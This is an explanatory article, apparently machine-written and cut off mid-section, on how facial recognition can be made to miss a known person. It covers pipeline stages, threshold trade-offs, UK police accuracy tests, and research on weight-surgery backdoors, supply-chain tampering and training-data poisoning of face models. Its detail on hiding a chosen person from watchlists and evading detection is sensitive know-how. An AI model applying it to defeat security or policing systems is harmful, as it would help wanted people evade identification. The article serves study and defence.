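# How facial recognition can be made to miss a known person

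## How does a facial recognition system decide that it has seen a known person?

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces. It takes a new image from a camera or a file, called the probe, and compares it with stored photographs of known people, called reference images. It then decides whether the new face is similar enough to a stored one to count as the same person. Phones use facial recognition to unlock, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces use it to look for suspects. The full set of reference images is called the gallery, and a gallery of people who should trigger an alert when seen is called a watchlist.

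A facial recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when it matches two different people, and a miss (also called a "false negative" or "false non-match" in the technical literature) occurs when it fails to match a person who is in the gallery. Much of the public debate is about false matches, because they lead police to innocent people. Misses matter to anyone who relies on the system for security, and a person who wants to go unrecognised, or somebody acting for that person, has several ways to cause one. Those ways depend on how the system reaches its decision.

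### Two tasks, and two kinds of model

In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the system compares a probe image with a single reference image, for example to check that a traveller is the person in a passport. In identification, or one-to-many search, it compares the probe with a whole gallery of images. A miss at a passport gate harms the traveller, who is stuck there and will complain, while a miss in a watchlist search lets a wanted person walk on.

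Police mostly use facial recognition for identification. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national measurement institute, tested three police uses of it. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Retrospective facial recognition searches a gallery using an image recorded earlier, such as a still from a shop camera. Operator-initiated facial recognition lets an officer photograph a person with a mobile device and search immediately. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, live systems scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, and police used retrospective facial recognition 252,798 times.

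The models behind these systems also come in two kinds. A closed-set model learns a fixed list of identities during training and can only sort a new face into one of them, so adding a person means training it again. An open-set model learns a general way of measuring how alike two faces are, and it must handle people who never appeared in its training data. A police watchlist needs an open-set model because officers add and remove names between deployments. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, point out that most published attacks on facial recognition target closed-set models. Showing that such an attack also works on a watchlist system would require further evidence.

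### One face, five stages

Suppose a woman whose photograph is on a watchlist walks past a camera. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of whole recognition systems, gives the usual sequence of stages as detection, alignment, antispoofing, embedding and matching. Each stage works on the output of the previous one, so her face has to get through all of them for the system to recognize her.

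First, a neural network scans the frame and returns a box around each face it detects, plus the positions of a few landmarks such as the eyes. If the person is looking down or someone is walking in front of them, the network may return no box, and the later stages never receive their face. Even good photographs can fail at this early stage. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports that when the laboratory tested the software behind the UK's Police National Database, some searches stopped with an "eyes not found" error. Staff marked the eye positions by hand in 28 images that had given odd results and ran the searches again. An investigator can do the same for one important still, but nobody does it for each face in a crowd.

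Alignment uses the landmarks to rotate, scale and crop the face to a standard position, so that tilting the head does not make a person look like someone else. If the landmarks are wrong, the system still processes the face, but the crop is distorted and later gets a low similarity score.

Antispoofing (the standards term is presentation attack detection) estimates whether the camera is capturing a live face or an artefact such as a printed photograph or a replayed video. It is meant to stop people from posing as others, and it also defends against masks and disguises. The antispoofing model can also cause a miss by mistaking a real face for a fake, because the system then rejects the probe before comparing it with anybody.

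Most of the research on attacks concerns the next stage, in which a network called a feature extractor turns the cropped face into an embedding. This is a list of numbers arranged so that images of one person lie close together and images of different people lie far apart. In the system that Zehavi and colleagues studied, the extractor turns an image of 76,800 numbers into an embedding of 512. Only the distances between embeddings are meaningful; no single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Blur, a turned head, ageing or deliberate interference can push a new embedding away from the person's earlier one.

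The last step, matching, compares her embedding with each one in the gallery and raises an alert if the best score reaches a set level, called the threshold. If the best score is even slightly lower, the system raises no alert.

A gallery photograph can also cause a miss. The laboratory loaded about 180,000 custody photographs for its tests, and the software could not extract usable facial details from some of them. When this happens, some products record a failure to enrol and others store an empty reference. If the reference is empty, the person is on the list, but no probe will ever match it.

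Le Roux and colleagues found that tampering with just one network in this chain was enough to compromise the whole system. They studied attackers who wanted to be matched to someone else, so the manipulated face still had to pass every stage up to the match. An attacker who wants to be missed has an easier task in that respect, because a failure at any one stage is enough.

### Similarity and the threshold

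The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one pictures each as an arrow from a common origin. For embeddings *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *b* and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions count. With two numbers instead of 512, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24 on top and 5 × 5 = 25 below, a similarity of 0.96. Arrows in the same direction score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

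The probe and reference image of the woman at the camera score 0.62, which corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees. The threshold is 0.40, or about 66 degrees, so the system declares a match. If something lowered the score for the same two images to 0.25, or about 76 degrees, the system would raise no alert, even though the woman had not changed and her photograph was still in the gallery. Any drop of more than 0.22 would make the system miss her, without her having to resemble anyone else.

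The operator could catch her again by lowering the threshold to 0.20, but more strangers would also clear it. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the best-known tests of face recognition, says that with a very high threshold the rate of false matches goes to zero and the rate of misses goes to one. The laboratory's test of the Police National Database software gives results for thresholds between the extremes. Its miss rates are the share of searches that did not return the right person.

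| Threshold | Misses, when the person was in the gallery | Searches returning a false match, when the person was not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

(Scores differ from product to product. One vendor's scale has thresholds like 0.9, another's 55, a third's 3500, and a number from one means nothing on another.)

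Each reference image added to the gallery is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. The laboratory estimates that a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false matches at the same threshold, while the miss rate barely changes. An operator with a large gallery therefore has a reason to set a higher threshold and accept that the system will miss more known people.

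Fairness is also a reason to raise the threshold. In the test above, a threshold of 0.80 produced false matches in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery and in 0.1% of those for white women. At 0.90 there were no false matches for any group, but misses replaced them, at rates of 13.1% for Black subjects, 8.7% for white subjects and 2.1% for Asian subjects.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for the national database after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The lost results surely included both true and false matches, but the two percentages don't show how many there were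 of each.

### How often systems miss people when nobody attacks them

Because of this trade-off, Essex Police (2026) tell the public that no single figure can describe accuracy. They instead give two measures: how often the system identifies people who are on the watchlist, and how often it raises an alert for people who are not. The miss rate is 100% minus the first measure. NIST reports it directly in its one-to-many tests as the false negative identification rate. NIST (2021) defines this rate as depending on the number of people enrolled, the number of candidates examined, and the threshold, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without those three numbers.

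The best products now miss very few people when the photographs are taken with the subject's cooperation. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it led NIST's latest one-to-many results in all the mugshot tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million identities, and that its errors on visa and border images were more than 40% lower than those of its 2025 entry. This is the vendor's own account, and the improvement is relative. A 40% reduction could be a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives an absolute figure for NEC, another large vendor, of 0.15% missed at a fixed rate of false positives, or about one search in 670.

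Mugshots are close to ideal material, though, because the photographer stands about two metres away and usually tells the subject to look at the camera. These error rates are also low enough that labelling errors in the test set affect them. For its 2021 report, NIST removed some images that did not belong in the set, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject, and every algorithm's miss rate fell.

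The British tests allow a closer look at image conditions, because the laboratory used the same 401 volunteers, mostly extras and police cadets, for still photographs and for street video. For the stills, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers 3,513 searches against about 180,000 images. The probes were custody-style portraits, officers' phone pictures, ordinary snapshots and selfies, all sharp and close up, with the eyes open. With a threshold anywhere from 3052 to 3981 the software missed nobody and made no false match. It took a much stricter setting, 8640, to produce misses in 10% of searches. (Zero in 3,513 is impressive, but the searches came from only 401 faces, and the pictures were not the grainy stills that detectives often have.)

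Faces are harder to recognise on the street. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of the vendor Corsight's software on recordings of nearly 4,000 walks by volunteers through police camera zones in London and Cardiff. The volunteers had mixed with the ordinary crowd on five days in the summer of 2022. The software missed 10.7% of them at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, 6.2% at 45 and 16.9% at 63. Misses also varied by place and day, from 6.7% at Piccadilly Circus on one date to 15.8% on Oxford Street on another. NEC's software had done about as well in the earlier test with these volunteers. Sims, in a security trade magazine, quotes the Metropolitan Police's figure of 89% correct matches at a threshold of 0.6 or above.

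If anything, those conditions helped the software. The weather was bright, the reference photographs were taken on the same day as the walks, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. They could wear hats and sunglasses. The laboratory noted that some people in a real crowd hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, but it did not set out to measure that.

A trial closer to ordinary police use found a much lower identification rate. In the first half of 2025, University of Cambridge researchers studied Essex Police's Corsight system, with paid actors playing the people on the watchlist. The system identified 50.7% of them at the same threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory's figures for the same vendor stay above 83% even at a threshold of 63, so the threshold alone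 cannot explain the gap. Cameras, lighting, software version, reference photographs and the actors' movements could each have contributed, but we can't tell which did from these figures.

How much difference an attack makes depends on the ordinary miss rate. On good stills that rate is near zero, so an attack that causes misses nine times in ten is a drastic change. In the street it is somewhere between a tenth and a half, so a person may go unrecognised without any attack. Chance misses are unreliable, however, whereas a deliberate attack could cause a miss repeatedly. If each pass were independent, someone facing a 10.7% miss rate would get past two cameras about 1% of the time, and someone facing 49.3% about 24% of the time. Passes are not really independent, since a bad reference photograph makes a miss more likely at every camera.

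### Why a miss is harder to notice than a false match

When the system makes a false match, it raises an alert, and an officer looks at it and sometimes questions an innocent person. Wilding and Boffey mention Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife campaigner who says that police detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him, and who took the Metropolitan Police to court. When the system misses a wanted person, there is no alert, so nobody stops that person and no record shows that they were there. In a retrospective search, the result for a missed person looks the same as the result for a stranger because, as the laboratory observes, the system treats the missed person as if they had no photograph in the database.

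Published statistics don't show how often the systems miss a known person. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live systems in 2024–25 were true, which is 99.5%. That percentage covers only alerts, so it could have been the same whether the cameras missed half the wanted people who walked by or none of them. Essex Police's report of a single false alert in more than 383,000 comparisons has the same limitation. National arrest figures can't be used to estimate the misses either because, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government keeps no central record of arrests that follow from live facial recognition.

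The laboratory could count misses only because it knew who had walked past. Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned on each of ten walks, so they could see from the log which walks had produced no alert. An operator who never sends known people past the cameras has no comparable log. If someone tampered with the system to make it miss one particular person, the usual figures would look as good as before.

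### The vocabulary of attack

An attack that causes a miss is called evasion, though research papers also call it dodging and biometric standards call it concealment. An attack that causes a match with someone else is called impersonation. The two often use similar techniques, but success at one does not show that an attack would succeed at the other. Le Roux and colleagues, for example, tested only impersonation.

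Some attacks change the model's input without changing the model. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered by optimisation, repeatedly adjusting it to worsen the model's answer until the model gets it wrong. The alteration can be digital, in the image file, or physical, on something the camera sees.

Other attacks change the model. Data poisoning, which means tampering with the images or labels a model learns from, is one way to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to a model while barely changing its ordinary performance. Many backdoors stay inactive until a trigger appears, which is a particular pattern or object such as a pair of glasses. Others need no such trigger. Zehavi and colleagues edited a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that one chosen person's ordinary face activated the backdoor.

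An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals and black-box if not. Le Roux and colleagues, however, call an attack black-box when the attacker can poison the data but cannot control the training process, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how much access a study assumed.

Zehavi and colleagues argue that an outsider will rarely control a security system's gallery, because its photographs come from curated government databases or from documents that are hard to forge. They consider the model an easier target, since developers commonly download a public one and adapt it.

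| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers inside the model | Control of the model file at some point before or during its use |
| Training data | Images or labels from which the model learns | A way to add or alter part of the dataset before training |
| Reference images | The stored photograph of the person | Influence over the photograph at enrolment, or write access to the gallery |
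| The face before the camera | What the camera sees | None to the system itself, though some methods need knowledge of the model or of the reference image |

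## Can a model's weights be altered so that it fails on one chosen person?

Yes, this has been done in at least one widely used research model, FaceNet. In work first posted in January 2023 and revised in June 2024, Zehavi and colleagues edited FaceNet's weights so that it stopped recognising one chosen person but still recognised nearly everyone else. The person needs no disguise or trigger, because the model fails on ordinary photographs of their face, including ones the attacker has never seen. The researchers call the technique weight surgery and this use of it a Shattered Class backdoor, where a class is all the images of one person.

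The alteration succeeds if the model almost never matches two different images of the chosen person and stays about as accurate on other people as before. A model that meets the first condition cannot reliably match the person to a watchlist. It also cannot reliably link their face on one street camera with the same face on another, which police sometimes want to do before they know whose face it is.

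### What the attacker needs

The attack is white-box and happens after training, so the attacker never touches the training data. The attacker edits only the last layer, which produces the embedding, and adds nothing to the network. They have some photographs of the person they want to hide and none of anyone else. They don't control the gallery or the probes, and they don't know who will be in the gallery or what threshold the operator will set.

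Most of these are limits that Zehavi and colleagues set themselves to show how little the attack requires. They also ruled out any retraining or search for good weights, so they calculate the edit directly from the photographs, which takes almost no computing time. The difficult requirement is write access to the weights. Someone with that access could break the model in many cruder ways, but the operator would soon notice if it failed on everybody.

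### Removing one direction

If we picture embeddings as arrows, the arrows for one person's images form a narrow cone. Other people's cones point in other directions, and a 512-dimensional space can hold a very large number of cones at nearly right angles to one another.

The embeddings of one person's images are arrows that form a cone. Each arrow has a part along the middle of the cone, which all the person's images share, and a part at right angles to it, which differs from photograph to photograph. The system recognises the person because the shared part is large. Weight surgery changes the last layer so that no embedding extends in the shared direction, which leaves only the differences between photographs.

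A case with three numbers instead of 512 shows what happens next. Suppose that a person's cone points straight up, along the third coordinate, and that two of their images have these embeddings:

A = (0.1, 0, 0.995)
B = (−0.1, 0, 0.995)

Both arrows have a length of almost exactly 1, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products: −0.01 + 0 + 0.99 = 0.98. The angle between them is about 11 degrees, and the system would declare a match at any sensible threshold.

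Without the third coordinate, the embeddings are (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). The products of their coordinates now add up to −0.01, and the product of their lengths is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dividing the first by the second gives a similarity of −1, which means the embeddings of the person's two images now point in opposite directions.

The removal shrinks each arrow to a tenth of its former length, but cosine similarity divides by length, so a trivial difference between two photographs now determines the whole score. A third image, C = (0, 0.1, 0.995), originally scores 0.99 against both A and B. After the removal, it is at right angles to both and scores 0. With more images, the arrows would point all around the circle.

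In the full space, the differences can vary across 511 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a typical pair of images ends up with a similarity near 0, and −1 would be very unusual. The woman in the earlier example scored 0.62 against her watchlist photograph. If her two images had only the shared direction in common, removing it would lower her score to about 0, which is below the threshold of 0.40, so the system would miss her.

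Zehavi and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits and restricted its embeddings to three numbers so that they could plot them. When they removed the direction of one digit, the embeddings of that digit's images spread out around a circle, while those of the other nine digits stayed in their clusters.

### Why other people still match

In the three-number case, a second person's cone could lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, with embeddings (0.995, 0.1, 0) and (0.995, −0.1, 0). Their similarity is 0.98. The third coordinate is already zero, so removing it changes nothing.

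A third person's cone might point halfway up, with embeddings (0.7, 0.1, 0.707) and (0.7, −0.1, 0.707). These also score 0.98 at first. After the removal they become (0.7, 0.1) and (0.7, −0.1), which score 0.96. The embeddings are about 30% shorter, but they still point in nearly the same direction because they share a large first coordinate.

The general rule is a rearrangement of an equation in the paper. Take two embeddings of length 1 with similarity *c*, and suppose that both extend a distance *s* in the direction to be removed. Then:

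similarity after removal = (*c* − *s*²) / (1 − *s*²)

The numerator loses the part of the match that came from the removed direction, and the denominator adjusts for the arrows being shorter. For someone unrelated to the hidden person, *s*² is tiny. It averages 1/512 for an arrow that points in a random direction, so a pair of images that scored 0.62 would now score about 0.619.

The edit reduces accuracy more for people who resemble the hidden person. Suppose someone's embeddings extend 0.40 in the removed direction, about as far as they can before the system starts to mistake that person for the hidden one. Two images of this lookalike that scored 0.62 would drop to 0.55 and still match, but a pair that scored 0.45 would drop to about 0.35 and fall below the threshold. A sister of the hidden person would therefore probably be missed somewhat more often than before, though average accuracy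 over thousands of unrelated people would hardly change.

### The test on FaceNet

The researchers used two ready-made versions of FaceNet, which other developers had trained on two collections of face images called VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace.

To check the effect on other people, they used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set with 13,233 images of 5,749 people. The test uses 3,000 pairs of images of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They also used SLLFW, a harder version in which the two people in each pair of different people look alike. For each test, they chose the match threshold that gave the best accuracy on nine tenths of the pairs and measured accuracy on the remaining tenth.

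For each attack, the researchers picked a person to hide at random from a separate collection of labelled photographs, leaving out anyone who was also in LFW. They used nine tenths of that person's images to work out the edit. They then formed every possible pair from the remaining images and counted how many failed to match. They ran 100 attacks for each combination of training set and test set, starting each one from a clean model.

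| Test set | Training set | Hidden person's pairs that failed to match | Accuracy on others after the edit | Accuracy on others before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 97.41% | 99.32% | 99.35% |
| LFW | CASIA-WebFace | 97.67% | 98.33% | 98.30% |
| SLLFW | VGGFace2 | 99.48% | 94.69% | 94.85% |
| SLLFW | CASIA-WebFace | 99.53% | 92.68% | 92.75% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 0.16 percentage points, or about ten more errors in 6,000 pairs. In one setting, accuracy rose slightly. The attack worked best on SLLFW because telling lookalikes apart requires a stricter threshold, which makes more of the hidden person's pairs fail to match.

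The results table omits how often the clean model failed on the hidden person's images, which would be the natural comparison, but we can put a rough limit on it. An accuracy of 99.35% means about 39 errors in LFW's 6,000 pairs. If all of them were misses, the miss rate would be 1.3% of the same-person pairs. So unless the photographs of the hidden people were much harder than LFW's, the edit raised the failure rate from around 1% to 97%.

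The researchers next tested ten celebrities, the people with the most photographs in the collection. They expected celebrities to be the hardest to hide, since developers build many training sets from pictures of celebrities found online, but their fame made little difference. With one celebrity hidden at a time, the share of pairs that failed to match ranged from 97.02% for the actor Logan Lerman to 98.31% for Margot Robbie, and accuracy on others never fell by more than 0.10 percentage points.

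They then hid all ten in one model, applying each edit as if the earlier ones were not there, to simulate several attackers who don't know about each other. The lowest figure was 96.39%, again for Lerman, and no celebrity's figure dropped by more than 1.01 points. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Zehavi and colleagues call that drop minimal. It is small in percentage points, but errors rose by nearly three quarters, from 0.65% to 1.13% of pairs.

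Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. An edit that removes ten directions also removes every mixture of them, so more strangers have embeddings with a sizeable component in the removed part of the space. Another group, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), re-ran the attack in *WIP*, a working draft mainly about detecting it. Accuracy on other people fell by around 3 points once they had hidden 40 people in one model. When they hid 57, the scores for two images of the same hidden person moved back towards those of an ordinary matching pair, and the model began to recognise some of the hidden people again. Weight surgery therefore suits somebody who wants to hide a handful of people, and could not hide a whole watchlist unnoticed.

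### Merging two people, and an earlier attack

An edit based on the same geometry can also produce a false match. Zehavi and colleagues describe a Merged Classes backdoor, which removes the direction that separates two people's cones so that the cones overlap. The system then treats the two as one person, so either could travel on the other's passport.

With the VGGFace2 version and LFW, 94.82% of the pairs containing one image of each merged person matched. Merging worked even on people who look nothing alike, with the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matching 98.47% of the time. But merging is more fragile than hiding. The combined cone is wider than either original, and under SLLFW's stricter threshold the success rate fell to 77.48% for one version of the model and 67.52% for the other. Merging many people also harms recognition of everyone else more than hiding them does.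 Khan and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 99.8% to 89.8% after merging 40 pairs of people.

An earlier attack on weights also aimed to cause false matches. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) tried to make a network accept an impostor's unaltered face as that of an enrolled user. They had no geometric account of which weights to change, so they made random changes to part of ResNet-50, a standard image network, kept the version that accepted the impostor most often without much harm to other results, and repeated the process from that version. A couple of hundred rounds took 12 to 18 hours.

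They tried 150 pairings of an impostor with a target. For 38% of the pairings, the search produced a model that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time, and for 15% of the pairings, the acceptance rate was at least 40%. A few models reached about 75%. All the models they counted stayed within 1.5 points of the original's accuracy on other people.

Zehavi and colleagues compare their 94.82% with an average of about 37% for this earlier method. The real gap is probably wider, because Dumford and Scheirer averaged only over the models that had passed the 15% mark and left out the pairings where the search failed. The comparison is also loose because the base models and thresholds differed. The earlier experiments did not try to make a network miss anyone. They are evidence that an attacker can target particular people by changing a model's weights, but the evidence that such a change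 can hide someone comes from the later work.

### A tampered model passed off as a fine-tuned one

The two teams make different assumptions about how an attacker reaches the weights. Dumford and Scheirer assume the attacker has already broken into the machine that runs the model and gained administrator rights. The attacker wants to leave something behind that will keep working, much like a rootkit, which is malicious software that hides deep in a computer's operating system.

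Zehavi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker downloads a public model and alters its last layer so that it fails on a chosen person. The attacker could then upload the result as a supposedly better fine-tuned version, without breaking into any system. Developers who adapt a public model usually fine-tune it by freezing most of the network and retraining the last layer on images suited to their own task. Anyone who compared the attacker's version with the original would find changes only in the last layer, as they would after ordinary fine-tuning.

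A cautious developer might test the model on LFW before using it, but the tampered version would score 99.32% compared with the original's 99.35%, a difference of two pairs in 6,000. The developer could find the backdoor by testing the model on the chosen person, but only the attacker knows who that is.

Comparing file hashes would not help much either. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. An operator who recorded the hash of a good model could catch a later break-in this way. But a newly fine-tuned model is a new file with no earlier hash to compare it with, as Khan and colleagues point out, and an attacker inside a system could wait for a routine update and make the change then. (Zehavi and colleagues did find a mathematical trace that the edit leaves in the last layer, though they also devised a version that removes it.)

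The supply-chain scenario has weaknesses that the paper does not explore. An attacker who uploads a model cannot control who downloads it. To hide a person from one police force, the attacker would need that force's supplier to choose the tampered model. A fugitive is unlikely to manage this, but someone who can influence the supplier has a better chance.

A second weakness is that the edit sits in the layer that the next developer is likely to retrain. Khan and colleagues found that the deepest layer with a non-linear step, which comes before the edited one, still separated images correctly, including those of hidden people. The network therefore still contains the information needed to recognise them. A developer who replaced the last layer with a newly trained one would presumably make the hidden person recognisable again, and lighter retraining might do so in part. Zehavi and colleagues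 showed that one hidden person stays hidden when an attacker adds another by the same method. They did not test whether the backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning, although the scenario depends a good deal on this.

### From pairs of images to a watchlist

All the success rates above come from comparing two images at a time, which is close to what happens at a passport gate. Neither team tested a gallery search, which differs in ways that could help or hurt the attacker.

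The number of reference images matters first. Police may hold several photographs of a wanted person, and one match is enough for an alert. If 2.59% of the hidden person's pairs still match, and each comparison were independent, a probe would match at least one of five reference images about 12% of the time. The comparisons are not really independent, so this is only a guide, but a miss rate of 97% per pair does not carry over to a well-stocked gallery. (A video camera multiplies the chances again, because it can supply many frames of the same walk.)

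The experiments used the match threshold that gave the best accuracy on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. Operators with large galleries tend to set a stricter threshold, and the SLLFW results suggest that hiding the chosen person gets easier as the threshold rises. The attack's effect on everyone else at a stricter threshold is less clear, because the miss rate at a very low false match rate could get noticeably worse while accuracy on balanced pairs stayed almost the same.

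Ranked lists are where I would expect the published figures to overstate the attack most.

In many retrospective searches, the software returns the most similar faces in the gallery and an investigator decides whether any of them match, so hiding a person requires lowering their rank in that list as well as pushing their score below a threshold. If weight surgery cut the score of the woman in the earlier example from 0.62 to 0.25, a live system with a threshold of 0.40 would miss her. But if strangers' embeddings pointed in random directions, nearly all their scores against her probe would lie within 0.15 of zero, and her photograph would probably still come first in a gallery of 180,000. Real strangers score higher, particularly those of the same sex and a similar age, so she might come tenth or two-hundredth. If her score fell to 0, about half the gallery would rank above her.

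How far a hidden person's images typically drop in a ranked list depends on how much their match scores fall, which the share of pairs below a threshold does not show. According to Khan and colleagues, the angle between two images of a hidden person widens by anything from 0 to 180 degrees, so some images would drop far down the list while others would stay near the top.

The choice of photographs also matters. In the experiments, the images used to compute the edit and those used to test it came from the same collection. A real attacker might have holiday photos, while the gallery holds a custody portrait and the probe is a blurred frame from a shop camera. If poor images shift a person's embeddings consistently, the direction estimated from good photographs would be slightly wrong, and the edit would leave part of what the images share. But poor images also get lower match scores without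 the edit, so the system could miss the person either more or less often than in the experiments.

### Does it work on newer models?

FaceNet dates from 2015. Zehavi and colleagues chose it because it performed best on LFW among methods with a peer-reviewed publication and because other researchers used it widely. It does much worse on harder image collections, and commercial products now use newer models. Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment on FaceNet, with the VGGFace2 weights and LFW, so their work confirms the original result but doesn't show that it holds for other models.

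In principle the attack should carry over. It needs a linear last layer, which only multiplies and adds, and a system that compares embeddings by angle, both of which are common. It also needs embeddings to spread through the space as the geometry assumes, but on this point the evidence from other models is less favourable to the attacker.

In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) examined several leading pretrained models and found that the embeddings lie close to a smaller space inside the full one. A model might output 512 numbers, but its outputs may vary appreciably in far fewer independent directions. This weakened the original attack, both for hiding people and for confusing them with each other. The researchers do not regard it as much protection, however, and propose a way for an attacker to get around it.

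The original method that worked on FaceNet works less well on some other models, but an attacker who knows why can adapt it. No one appears to have published a test of weight surgery, original or adapted, on a current commercial product or on any system that police use.

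## Can poisoned training data make a model miss someone?

Poisoned training data could probably make a face recognition system miss someone, but nobody appears to have shown this. Researchers have poisoned face recognition models so that they mistake one person for another, and general person detectors so that they overlook anyone in a particular T-shirt. These experiments suggest that poisoning could also make a face recognition model miss a wanted person, at least one who wears a trigger such as the T-shirt.

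Poisoning requires less access than weight surgery. The attacker never touches the model and only has to add some images to the data that somebody else will train it on.

### How a model learns a backdoor

During training, a model processes a large set of labelled images in batches. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

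Suppose an attacker takes photographs of many different people, adds the same pair of glasses to each, and labels them all as one man. The faces differ but the glasses are in every picture, so the easiest way for the model to fit the false labels is to associate the glasses with that man. The rest of the training set has correct labels and no such glasses, so the model also learns to recognise faces as usual. The glasses are now a trigger, but a developer who tests the model on ordinary photographs will see normal accuracy because none of them contains the glasses.

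This is a poisoned-label attack. Its weakness is that anyone who looks through the man's folder will see other people's faces. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) describes a clean-label attack as one that leaves every label unchanged. The attacker alters only the images, for example by adding the trigger to genuine photographs of the man, which still carry his name. The model can then learn to rely on the trigger to identify him, although his real face is also in the photographs. *Wicked Oddities*, a 2025 conference paper, studies an attacker who supplies images of only one person and knows nothing about the model or the other people in the training set. Anyone who contributes their own photographs to a dataset is in roughly that position.

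### The first attack on face classifiers

The attack on face recognition goes back to 2017, when Chen, Liu and colleagues poisoned two open-source models in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They assumed an attacker who did not know the model's design and could not see the training set. They had in mind an insider who could slip a few extra images into a company's training data while working on the team that collects and labels it.

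In one version of the attack, the key was a single image, and the model learned to give the attacker's chosen label to that image and close variants of it. Five poisoned samples were enough, in a training set of about 600,000. In the other version, the key was a pattern that the attacker could add to any face. With about 50 poisoned samples, or one in 12,000, the model gave the chosen label to more than 90% of the faces with the pattern. Chen and colleagues also used a physical key, a certain pair of reading glasses. Different people wearing them could pass as the target from different camera angles, while a different pair had no effect.

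The attacks were meant to get someone into a building or an account as somebody else. But the models were closed-set, meaning they give each face exactly one label, so every impersonation is also a miss. A model that labels a wanted man as the chief executive has failed to identify him. Police watchlists work differently, so this does not settle whether poisoning could make them miss someone.

### Why the result does not carry over to a watchlist

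The people on a watchlist are usually absent from the training data. Developers often train an open-set extractor as a classifier with one label for each person in the training set, then discard the labels and keep only the part that produces embeddings. If an attacker wants the model to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a particular man, and that man was not in the training set, there is no label for the attacker to use. The poisoned data has to change how the model arranges faces in general, in a way that carries over to people who were not in the training set.

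In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested whether the older attacks can do this. They trained four well-known face recognition models on poisoned sets of 5 to 100 people, then tested them in open-set use. The table gives the results on the LFW photographs for 100 people, with digitally added sunglasses as the trigger. The threshold allows one false match per thousand comparisons of different people.

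| Model | Ordinary pairs of the same person that it missed | Trigger images that failed to match the target |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| ArcFace | 59.1% | 29.5% |
| MagFace | 77.3% | 93.1% |
| QMagFace | 75.6% | 92.7% |

With the older methods, the backdoor mostly failed on three of the four models. It worked better on ArcFace, but that model missed 59% of ordinary pairs, so no operator would accept it. Training on so few people, rather than the poison, probably caused many of those misses, since models trained on only five people missed between 91% and 98% of ordinary pairs.

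Voth and colleagues then proposed a new loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. One part keeps the model's behaviour normal when there is no trigger, and the other produces the false match when there is one. They present it as an effective way to plant a backdoor in an open-set model. But the attacker must control the training procedure to use it, so adding images to somebody else's dataset is no longer enough.

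Research on detecting backdoors also gives open-set models little or no consideration, according to Unnervik's (2024) thesis on backdoors in face recognition.

### Poisoning one component of a whole system

Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor in an open-set extractor. They used a much larger training set than Voth's team, with thousands of identities, which may be why their poisoned models still worked normally on ordinary faces. Their study, accepted at a 2026 IEEE security conference, also measured what happens to an attack as it passes through a full system.

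They combined two face detectors, two antispoofing models and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and ran 15 attack scenarios with only one component compromised at a time. Most used poisoned data, though one attack also altered the training loss and another used an optimised mask against clean models. They tested the pipelines on 4,096 pictures of 256 people. Half the pictures showed live faces and half showed spoofs, such as printed photographs.

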